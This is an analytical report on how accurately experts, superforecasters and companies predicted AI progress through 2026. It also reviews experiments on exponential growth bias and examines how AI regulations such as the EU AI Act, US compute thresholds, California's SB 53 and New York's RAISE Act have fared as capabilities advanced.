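LiveCodeBench Pro tests hard competitive programming. The median expert did not expect a score of 33% until the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached that score shortly after the survey closed in December 2025. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. A reader of the institute's article observed that the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five.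 Earlier leading models had each solved one, and three different problems between them. The forecast was clearly too low, but 15 problems are too few to show by how much.

The forecasts of METR's 80% horizon were out of date even sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute collected them between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute's report, says that METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May. That figure is within about half an hour of what experts and superforecasters expected for the end of December.

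In the same survey, the median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes about 2.4 doublings. At 196 days per doubling, the slowest of METR's rates, that would take until August 2027, and at 110 days until January 2027. The experts were not simply extending the trend, though they may have had reasons to expect a slowdown.

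When LEAP members forecast AI use at work, they saw a starting value of 2% for late 2024, and a typical forecast for the end of 2025 was double that. A later version of the source study raised the starting value to about 4.1%. On the revised figures, use grew by around 40%, so the panel overestimated the growth even though its forecast for the end of 2025 was too low.

Few people foresaw how quickly AI would advance in research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them. LEAP's experts had given a 20% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2030, and Todd had given 7% by the end of 2027. Todd says he had expected a wider gap between answering hard questions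 with known solutions and finding new ideas. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt did predict such progress in July 2025, but the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

### Jobs and economic output

Most forecasters, including Todd, did not expect large effects on GDP or employment by now, and so far there have been none. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) cites a review by the International Center for Law and Economics that found little evidence in most datasets of economy-wide job losses or falling wages.

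This is weak evidence of the forecasters' skill, because almost anyone would have predicted no large effect over 18 months. The panel's forecast for the end of 2030 will be a better test. The median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between January 2025 and then, compared with 6.8% if the previous trend continued.

### Which groups came closest

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public have been the least accurate, AI experts have done better but still predicted progress that was too slow, and company leaders have been slightly too optimistic. The evidence is stronger for some parts of this ranking than for others.

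The public fairly consistently ranks near the bottom in how much AI progress it predicts. In LEAP's first three surveys, members of the public predicted less progress than experts in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. Superforecasters' predictions were far below those of experts in 2022, close to them in 2025, and slightly above them in spring 2026 on the 80% horizon. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament, but they may not do so in the next one.

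Experts' fields made little difference to their forecasts. When the institute compared computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists, only 7.8% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. On this evidence, including several professions on an advisory panel, as governments often do for balance, would not ensure a range of views on AI progress. Individual experts still disagree widely. About half of the total variation in their forecasts comes from differences between people, and half from each person's own uncertainty.

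Company leaders are the hardest group to judge because their claims are often vague. Todd suggests that a listener who took "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11 prominent predictions and counts four of the five settled ones as misses. Three of the four came from company leaders:

- Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025;
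- Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code;
- Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The two assessments are compatible because a prediction that comes true a year late is a miss in the ledger but nearly right by Todd's standard. Which standard to use depends on the decision. A year's delay matters little to someone drafting a law that will last a decade, but a great deal to an agency deciding whom to hire this year.

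The AI Futures Project has graded its own April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that AI has progressed at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the measures included. At 75% of that pace, the 17 months to September 2026 brought about 13 months of the scenario's progress. Todd regards the scenario as one of the most accurate forecasts. It predicted faster progress than occurred, while most forecasts predicted slower progress.

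The average pace hides large errors in both directions. The scenario put the leading company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. It also predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, which the group thinks has not happened. The group says its biggest error was predicting that the public would care much more about AI than one poll suggests. The group has removed some older predictions from the grading, including its benchmark forecasts for mid-2025.

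AI systems have themselves become competitive forecasters. In summer 2026, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. De Neufville (2026), who has worked with an AI forecasting company, notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that the Forecasting Research Institute also announced probable parity in July.

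Ministries could therefore soon get good forecasts cheaply and within hours. But researchers have mostly tested AI on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, among those that still need study. Asking what will happen if a government passes a particular rule is also a conditional question.

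### Problems with the comparison

Todd's article is the broadest comparison available, but he chose which forecasts to discuss and included his own. He rates his own as better than most, though he does report large failures, including the 7% for a Millennium problem. The Forecasting Research Institute and the AI Futures Project also grade their own work, and the AI Futures Project helped write Epoch AI's analysis of the 2025 survey.

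The choice of questions matters more. Most of Todd's examples of underestimation concern mathematics, programming and revenue, where AI has advanced fastest. A list of questions about public opinion, employment and Chinese industrial policy would have made forecasters look as if they expected too much change.

The outcomes are also far from independent. A company that trains a better reasoning model raises scores on mathematics and programming together, and revenue follows. If n outcomes all have a correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as

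n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With five questions and a correlation of 0.8, that is 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2. Five forecasts that were too low may therefore amount to little more than one surprise.

Scoring forecasts before their deadline also introduces a bias. A forecast of the highest score by the end of 2026 can prove too low at any time, but it can't prove too high until the year is over. Any tally in October will therefore include the forecasts that AI has already exceeded and omit those it may never reach. Todd acknowledges that his median forecast of $225 billion in frontier AI revenue by the end of 2026 could be too high. The same bias applies to the panel's forecasts for 2030.

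These problems cast more doubt on the ranking of groups than on the overall finding, because 32% is a poor forecast of 94% under any scoring method.

### Todd's two explanations

Todd first blames his errors on how often he put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He did this because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster pace that began in 2024 would last. Suppose a quantity used to double every seven months and now doubles every four. Over 20 months, the old rate multiplies it by 7 and the new one by 32. A forecast at the midpoint on a logarithmic scale would be 15, about half the actual value if the new rate continues.

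That was a reasonable choice at the time. If a forecaster thinks two trends are equally likely and predicts something in the middle, the forecast will be wrong whichever trend continues. A better forecast would have described both possibilities, because a single number in the middle hides that the forecaster does not expect that outcome. This also explains why so many forecasts failed together, since forecasters in every subject were making the same bet about the same change of pace.

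Todd's other explanation is that he misread logarithmic progress, a mistake psychologists have studied in experiments. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, and an equivalent step would take a score from 10% to 20%. Todd had been thinking of it as a gain of two percentage points, which would take a score from 10% to 12%.

Percentages cannot keep doubling, so near the middle of the scale it is better to work with the odds, the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 19% in April 2025 to 40% at the end of the year, which raised the odds from 0.23 to 0.67, or 2.8-fold, in about eight months. Another 2.8-fold rise in the odds by September 2026 would have given a score of about 65%, while another 21-point rise in the score would have given 61%.

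The two methods give similar forecasts because the score was already in the middle of the scale, and both forecasts are far below 94%. Misreading the scale therefore can't explain most of this error, though it could explain errors in forecasts that started from very low scores. Progress on FrontierMath really did speed up in 2026, and Todd says he gave too little weight to that possibility.

### Whether to raise the next forecast

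One simple correction is to add the average past error to every new forecast. The argument for it is that forecasts of AI test results were too low in Steinhardt's contest, in the XPT and again for 2026. But even if forecasters were equally likely to be too high or too low, three periods in a row would all come out low one time in eight. The 2016 survey and the FrontierMath forecasts for 2025 were also exceptions to the pattern.

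It is also hard to know how much to correct a forecast. On FrontierMath, the forecast by AI Digest's respondents for the end of 2025 needed no correction, but Todd's forecast for the following year needed to be nearly tripled. No single factor would have corrected both, even though they concerned the same test and came from people who took rapid progress seriously.

Forecasters also correct themselves. Todd says that he had fixed both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's eventual impact on society. If a forecast already corrects for last year's errors, adjusting it for them again counts the same evidence twice.

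The direction of recent revisions is a poor guide too. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that forecasters' dates for AGI moved earlier in 2023 and 2024, mostly later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. A policymaker who followed each change would have reversed course twice in about two years.

A more defensible approach is to compare each forecast with the current trend, measured on a suitable scale. If a forecast is well below the trend and the forecaster gives no specific reason for a slowdown, the record justifies revising it toward faster progress. The panel's 2030 date for an eight-hour horizon is a good candidate for this revision. A forecast that already follows the trend doesn't need it, although its upper range should allow for acceleration. Forecasts of employment and economic output have no comparable history of being too low, so a labour ministry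 has no reason to raise them just because models have done better on mathematics than expected.

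## Experiments on how people judge exponential growth

Many people share Todd's habit of reading a doubling as a small fixed gain. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias, the tendency to expect a quantity that grows by a constant percentage to grow by something closer to a constant amount. Some writers say this bias is why people fail to grasp how fast AI is progressing. Experiments have found the bias repeatedly since the 1970s, but they have mostly tested students and online workers, on subjects such as pollution, savings and disease.

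### The first experiments

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people short series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, with one number for each year, and asked them to predict a later value. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the series reaches about 22,000 five years later. Two-thirds of the participants gave an answer less than a tenth of the correct value, according to Teichman and Zamir (2022).

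Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, describe these answers with a simple model. If the true series multiplies by e^b each year, people extend it as if it multiplied by

α × e^(βb)

Here β is the share of the true exponent that a person uses, and α reflects a general willingness to name large numbers. For most participants, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. In the series above, b is 1. If α is also 1, someone who saw the numbers would predict about 400 instead of 22,000, and someone who saw a graph would predict about 180.

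Seeing more data did not help people extrapolate exponential growth. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 psychology students three, five or seven points from the same stretch of a curve. For one series where the correct answer was about 8,100, their fitted results imply typical predictions of about 780 from three points, 440 from five and 320 from seven. The students who saw three points were no more sensitive to growth than the others, but they were more willing to give large numbers. The researchers suggest that people judge growth from the differences between neighbouring points, which shrink as the points get closer together. If so, adding more models to a chart of AI progress will not by itself make the trend easier to grasp.

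People did better when the series fell instead of rising. Timmers and Wagenaar showed 35 students falling series such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403, which reaches 3 five years later. The typical student who predicted a value now used more than half of the exponent, and the best quarter got the exponent about right. Other students, who predicted when a series would reach a given level, did better still.

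### Savings, debt and economic growth

The bias also appears at slower growth rates, such as those of personal savings. In an experiment in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years. At 5% interest, $1,000 grows to about $7,000 in that time, but adding the first year's interest of $50 every year gives only $3,000.

The economics blog Econlib (2009) quotes a study of how people estimate the cumulative effect of economic growth. Growth of 5% a year for 25 years adds up to 238.64%. Around 90% of participants guessed too low, and only 10% to 15% gave an answer between half and double the true figure. Experts underestimated by less than other people.

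These mistakes may cost people money. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) cites earlier research by Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman, who found that people with a stronger bias borrow more and save less. This is a correlation, and people who are bad at arithmetic may manage money badly for other reasons too.

### The COVID-19 experiments

Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020) tested the bias on real COVID-19 data in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*. They recruited 334 online workers from 43 countries, showed each person three weekly case totals from an unnamed country, and asked for the next two. Predictions within 5% of the actual figure earned a bonus. When the data came from early in an outbreak, the median prediction for the fifth week was 1,081 cases, while the actual average was 9,189.

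The researchers measured the error on a logarithmic scale:

bias = (log N − log P) / (log N − log L)

N is the actual number, P the prediction and L the last number the person saw. A perfect prediction has a bias of 0, and someone who expects no further growth has a bias of 1. Someone who expects a tenfold rise when the actual rise is hundredfold has a bias of 0.5. The median bias was 0.42 for the fourth week and 0.46 for the fifth. People expected growth to speed up, but by much less than it did.

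Banerjee and colleagues randomly assigned people to see either a graph or the raw numbers. The average bias was 0.48 with the graph and 0.37 with the numbers, so showing the numbers reduced the bias by just under a quarter. Experience did not help. People in countries with at least 1,000 cases were more biased than people in countries with fewer than 100, and the researchers could not explain why.

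*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three studies conducted in the United States in March 2020. In the first, participants estimated the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

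In the third study, all participants learned the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days. Some then predicted the number 15 days ahead directly, while others first made four predictions at three-day intervals. The step-by-step group's final estimates were 173% higher, and it also supported social distancing more. Because the researchers assigned the groups at random, this is good evidence that a better grasp of growth can change political opinions, at least about a danger that already dominates the news.

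### Charts and wording

Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, found that people extend exponential trends much more accurately on logarithmic charts than on ordinary ones. People underestimated growth most on ordinary charts that set early growth in the context of a more advanced epidemic, but this context made no difference on logarithmic charts. These results are consistent with those of Banerjee and colleagues, who compared numbers with only one style of graph.

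Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, had 521 people extend trends in scatterplots. Participants did well on straight trends but underestimated exponential ones when the data were noisy. Logarithmic axes and mathematical knowledge reduced the error. Data on AI capability are very noisy, so a chart with linear axes probably makes the trend especially hard to judge.

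However, a reader can extend a line on a logarithmic chart correctly without understanding it. A reader who ignores the axis labels may see a steady climb and miss that each step multiplies the quantity.

Wording also affects how well people judge exponential growth. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* reports less bias when people learn a doubling time instead of a daily growth rate, and when they are asked how much time a measure would gain instead of how many cases it would prevent. Between 83% and 91% of the participants who had to estimate case numbers believed that others would underestimate the numbers, yet they underestimated them too. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, likewise found that the bias persisted in a highly educated group that knew about it.

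A warning may therefore do little on its own. In their second study, Lammers and colleagues reduced the bias with three sentences of instruction, but those sentences also told people that cases were doubling every three days. The doubling time may have helped more than the warning.

### Whether policymakers do better

There is much less evidence about policymakers. In *Responding Linearly in Nonlinear Problems*, Dutt and Gonzalez note a lack of research on people with policy backgrounds and report a small experiment. Of the 67 participants, 23 had or were studying for degrees in politics, business, economics, policy or law.

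The task was about how long carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere. The time in years is 100 divided by the percentage that natural processes remove each year. A fall in the removal rate from 0.3% to 0.1% adds 667 years, while a much larger fall from 2.2% to 1.1% adds only about 45. Participants had to rank five such changes by their effect on this time, and nobody in either group got the order right.

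Without a hint, 80% of the policy group and 88% of the others ranked the changes by a rule that assumed a straight-line relationship. When the instructions suggested converting the percentages into years first, the shares were 54% and 79%. The hint may have helped the policy group, but the difference between eight people out of 10 and seven out of 13 could easily be due to chance. The relationship in the task was also not exponential, and the participants, whose average age was 25, were not serving officials. The experiment suggests only that a policy education does not prevent people from assuming a straight-line relationship.

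None of these experiments shows how ministers or legislators change their minds after hearing a forecast or expert evidence. Wagenaar and Timmers also gave students 20 seconds for each problem, whereas a ministry has analysts, spreadsheets and weeks to prepare. The bias is therefore more likely to affect a politician's first impression of whether AI deserves attention than the figures in a formal assessment.

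### How far the bias explains slow reactions to AI

No published experiment appears to have tested whether the bias affects how people judge AI progress. The papers that connect the two do so by analogy. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI may be another case of people failing to understand exponential growth. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) calls that failure humanity's greatest weakness, following a well-known remark by the physicist Albert Bartlett.

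A simple experiment could test whether people underestimate AI progress because they doubt something about AI in particular. Researchers could show one group the measured time horizons of past AI models and another group the same numbers without saying what they described, then ask both groups to predict the next two years. If both groups guessed equally low, the cause would be difficulty extrapolating the numbers. If the first group guessed lower, doubts about AI would be part of the cause.

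Banerjee and colleagues found that, during the pandemic, people with a stronger bias reported taking fewer precautions and were less troubled by others breaking the rules. But even then, the measures of bias alone accounted for no more than about 2.4% of the variation in any of these attitudes.

Some politicians may simply have reasonable doubts. The early experiments had a right answer because the researchers had chosen the formula, but nobody knows the formula for AI progress. The simplest levelling-off curve from Ge and colleagues soon failed, but the next few years remain uncertain. Politicians with such doubts should consider a wide range of outcomes possible, including very fast progress. A legislator whose highest estimate is well below the current trend either has a specific reason to expect a slowdown or has a poor grasp of the growth.

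Distrust of AI companies is reasonable too. A company that is raising money has an incentive to predict rapid progress whether or not it expects any, so its prediction alone is weak evidence. But this is no reason to dismiss measurements by outside groups such as METR and Epoch AI.

Short electoral terms discourage politicians from accepting costs now to prevent harm later, even if they understand the trend. Short terms explain inaction on AI less well than inaction on slower problems, because a four-year term contains about 13 doublings at METR's latest doubling time of 110 days. A politician who believed the trend would continue should expect some of the consequences before the next election.

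The bias probably plays some part, but nobody has measured how large it is compared with these other causes.

### Apparent pauses and lost credibility

Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, argues that if progress seemed to stop, politicians would become complacent while industry pressed them to remove restrictions to revive growth. Risks could build up in the meantime. Computing power would keep getting cheaper and more products would have AI built in, so the next advance could be faster and spread sooner than the last.

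Leicht adds that advocates who overstate near-term progress make this worse, and compares them to the boy who cried wolf. If they warn that the next generation of models will help terrorists build biological weapons and it does not, politicians may treat the whole warning as disproved and distrust the advocates' later proposals, even those that rest on better evidence.

The argument is plausible, but Leicht does not measure how much credibility forecasters lose when a forecast fails. Understatement is also a risk, since most groups of forecasters have expected too little progress on AI tests. Overstatement is a greater danger in claims about misuse, jobs or public opinion, where effects can lag far behind test scores. Leicht advises mentioning the possibility of a plateau from the start, so that a pause does not look like a refutation.

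The article's timing shows that a lull can be misleading. Leicht wrote it in August 2024, when investors were beginning to question whether AI would be profitable. A month later OpenAI released o1, and reasoning models began to improve rapidly.

### Presenting a capability trend

A briefing for a minister or committee should give the doubling time and work through the doublings one at a time. In *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect*, Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues (2022) found that people pay too little attention to the size of very large sums of public spending, so the briefing should use few numbers and put them in familiar units. For example, "two working weeks" is easier to judge than "4,800 minutes".

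Nearly all the remedies in these experiments encourage people to extend an exponential trend more faithfully. That makes their forecasts more accurate only if the trend continues, so the briefing should also include a slower case. Suppose that models can complete tasks that take a person two working days, and that the length of these tasks has been doubling every four months.

| Months from now | If the doubling continues | If growth levels off towards 10 days |
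|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 days | 2 days |
| 4 | 4 days | 3.3 days |
| 8 | 8 days | 5 days |
| 12 | 16 days | 6.7 days |
| 16 | 32 days | 8 days |

A logarithmic chart with error bars could accompany the table, with a sentence explaining that each step up the axis multiplies the task length. A series that falls over time, such as the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score, may also help.

The most useful question an adviser can put to the committee may be when models will be able to do a particular job, such as breaking into a hospital's network without help, rather than how capable they will be in 2029. The committee can then compare that date, under both the fast and the slow case, with the date a new rule would take effect.

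## What happened to rules that were built on forecasts

Governments and companies have written rules for AI models that did not yet exist. Each rule rests on an assumption about progress, such as how much computing power a dangerous model will need. Lawmakers have since amended, postponed or revoked most of them, but not always because of a poor forecast. If a perfect forecast of AI capabilities, available when drafting began, would not have changed the outcome, the cause was probably procedure, politics or lobbying.

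### The EU AI Act and the models that overtook it

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal regulated AI mainly by its intended purpose. A system for sorting job applications would count as high-risk, so its maker would have to meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. The maker of a spam filter would have almost no duties. The Commission expected the technology to change and asked for the power to update the lists of programming techniques that counted as AI and of high-risk uses.

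Neither power would have covered large language models properly, because such a model has no single purpose. The same model can sort job applications, write poetry or look for weaknesses in a computer network. The proposal placed no duties on developers of these models, although GPT-3 was already 11 months old.

Member states began discussing general-purpose systems in late 2021, and the European Parliament added duties for "foundation models" in June 2023. Negotiators agreed on a separate chapter for general-purpose models that December, after France, Germany and Italy pressed for self-regulation instead.

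| Date | Stage of the AI Act | OpenAI's models at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3 is 11 months old |
| 6 December 2022 | Member states agree their position | ChatGPT is six days old |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament agrees its position | GPT-4 is three months old |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal | GPT-4 is nine months old |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | o1 follows six weeks later |
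| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | GPT-5 follows five days later |
| 27 July 2026 | Amendment postpones high-risk duties | GPT-5.6 is a month old |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models | GPT-6 Astra follows a month later |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses apply | Unknown |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI in regulated products apply | Unknown |

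The first binding duties on general-purpose models took effect 51 months after the proposal. Even at the longest of METR's doubling times, 196 days, time horizons double about eight times in that period and become about 250 times as long.

A perfect forecast in 2021 would almost certainly have changed the proposal, so the missing chapter was a failure of forecasting. Legislators could add the chapter only because the bill was still under negotiation. If the Act had passed in 2022, they would have needed a new law.

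The high-risk duties were postponed for other reasons. The amendment that postponed them, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days before many of them would have applied. The Commission's main reason was that the bodies writing the technical standards had fallen behind. Some governments had also not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. Industry had lobbied for a delay too, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies called for a two-year pause.

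A better forecast of AI progress would not have produced the standards any sooner, and it might have strengthened the case against waiting for them. The duties for listed uses now start 16 months later than planned, and at METR's latest doubling time of 110 days, time horizons would grow about 20-fold in that time. The Commission had first proposed to start the duties once it confirmed that standards were ready, or by the dates in the table at the latest, but the final amendment kept only the dates.

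The rule-making process also gave developers of general-purpose models little notice. A code of practice due by 2 May 2025 appeared in July. On 18 July, 15 days before the duties applied, the Commission adopted its guidelines on who has to meet them, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the EU AI Act. GPT-4 was the leading model when negotiators settled the rules, but OpenAI withdrew it from its developer service in October 2026, ten months before that deadline.

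The Act's review clauses are slow too. Under Article 112 of the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission must check the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices every year. It must report by 2 August 2028 on whether to add whole new areas of high-risk use, and by 2 August 2029 on the Act in general, then repeat both reports every four years. The first report is due on the day the postponed rules for products begin to apply, so it can't draw on any experience of them. OpenAI's last two generations took 29 months and 13 months to arrive, so two or more new generations could easily appear in the four years before each report is repeated.

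### The European compute threshold

The Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test these models for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A model legally poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models (reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*).

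This definition moves with the frontier, but it is hard to apply to a model that is still in training. The Act therefore also presumes that a model qualifies if its training compute exceeds a set threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as amended to July 2026, sets this threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, counting all the computation used for training.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the threshold was already half the compute used to train a leading model when negotiators agreed on it. The European Commission says in a Q&A that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models. The Commission estimated that training with that much compute cost tens of millions of euros, and noted that only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk.

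Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is only presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer can argue that it does not. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. When it does so, it must consider criteria such as the model's size, benchmark results and number of users.

Article 51 also requires the Commission to change the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a short law that takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if either asks for more time. This is far quicker than the original duties, which took four years and three months to come into force. But the article sets no date or measurement that would make a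 change necessary. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in July 2026, three years and four months after GPT-4's release.

### Thresholds in the United States

President Biden set the first American compute threshold in an executive order he signed on 30 October 2023. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and safety tests for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³.

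The commerce secretary was supposed to replace these figures with more carefully chosen technical conditions and update them regularly. That would have been quicker than the European procedure, because one official could have acted without a parliament's consent. But an executive order is also easy to undo. President Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had completed the detailed reporting rules it proposed in September 2024.

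The order's forecast was reasonable. Its threshold was about five times GPT-4's estimated compute, so it targeted the next generation of models. Epoch AI's compute estimate for Grok 4, released in July 2025, is five times the threshold. The order ended because a new president opposed it, and even a perfect forecast would not have prevented that.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

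A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same compute figure. The two bills differ much more in what they require of companies. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, and would have let the state sue them over severe harm. SB 53 mainly requires them to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Industry had lobbied hard against the earlier bill. The objection to size as a measure of danger was sound, but it can't be the main reason Newsom vetoed one bill and signed the other.

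SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million. The law's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations includes any later fine-tuning, as PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* notes, so a developer cannot stay below it by dividing training into stages.

The California Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year from 1 January 2027. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* lists "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" as the terms the department must assess. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the department cannot change the definitions itself and may only offer guidance to the legislature. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, 27 months after Newsom signed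 the law. If the largest training runs grew fivefold each year, they would by then be 37 times as big as when he signed it. The law's findings acknowledge that smaller companies or models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and leave that problem to future legislation.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act had a similar history. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, 18 months after the legislature passed it.

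The original version of New York's RAISE Act applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million worth of computing. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version uses California's definition instead. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

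Hochul's stated reason was that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). None of these changes followed from new evidence about AI progress. They brought New York's law closer to California's and made it cheaper for companies to comply, although New York kept a stricter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours compared with California's 15 days. The amended law also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules, which California's technology department lacks.

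| Rule | Compute threshold | Other test | How the threshold can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Commission can designate smaller models | Delegated act by the Commission |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological data | None | Decision by the commerce secretary |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $500 million revenue for the main duties | New law, after a yearly recommendation |
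| New York RAISE Act, as passed | 10²⁶ | $100 million computing cost | Replaced before taking effect |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | $500 million revenue for the main duties | Follows California's definition |

### How a fixed threshold ages

A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time because growth in computing power brings more ordinary models above it, and better algorithms let developers build models with a given dangerous ability without reaching it.

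The first change is already visible in Europe. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold. That is a large number for a threshold meant to identify the most advanced models. Grok 4's estimated training compute was 50 times the European threshold and five times the American one. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year from that level, they will use 1,250 times the European threshold and 125 times the American one by July 2027.

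Smaller developers follow the leaders across the threshold. Suppose a company trains its models with a hundredth of the leader's compute, and both companies' compute grows fivefold a year. The smaller company will cross any fixed threshold

log 100 / log 5 = 2.9 years

after the leader. Cheaper chips make this easier. If a run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost €30 million in 2024 and chips improve by a factor of 1.49 a year for each euro spent, the same run will cost about €6 million in 2028. A university consortium or a medium-sized company could afford that.

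Many of these models will be far behind the most advanced ones, so they should not count as having systemic risk under the Act's definition. Their developers would have to rebut the presumption separately for each model. Each rebuttal would leave a regulator with few technical staff less time to test the models that do pose systemic risk.

Efficiency has the opposite effect. Suppose an ability first appears in a model trained with R FLOP, the legal threshold is T, and better algorithms divide the compute needed for that ability by e each year. Developers will be able to produce the ability without reaching the threshold after

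log(R / T) / log e

years. The table applies this to an ability that first appears in a training run the size of Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until it falls below 10²⁶ | Time until it falls below 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2.3 years | 5.6 years |
| 3× | 1.5 years | 3.6 years |
| 10× | 0.7 years | 1.7 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold each year. At that rate, if a dangerous ability first appeared just after SB 53 took effect, models below California's compute threshold could have it before the technology department began its first review. If the gain were twofold, the legislature would have time to amend the law twice. This uncertainty makes it very hard to say how long any threshold will remain adequate.

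Because of these two effects, no fixed threshold can work well for long. A lower threshold covers dangerous models for longer, but it also burdens small developers and soon covers many harmless models. Europe can partly correct for this by designating smaller models, but only after someone notices a model's dangerous ability. California's definition includes no such power.

Bengio and colleagues also report a shift towards improving models after their initial training. This weakens the thresholds further. The European and Californian thresholds both count later training, but that may make little difference. The reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek's model into R1 cost only about $1 million, so a developer could add step-by-step reasoning to a model while barely changing its total training compute.

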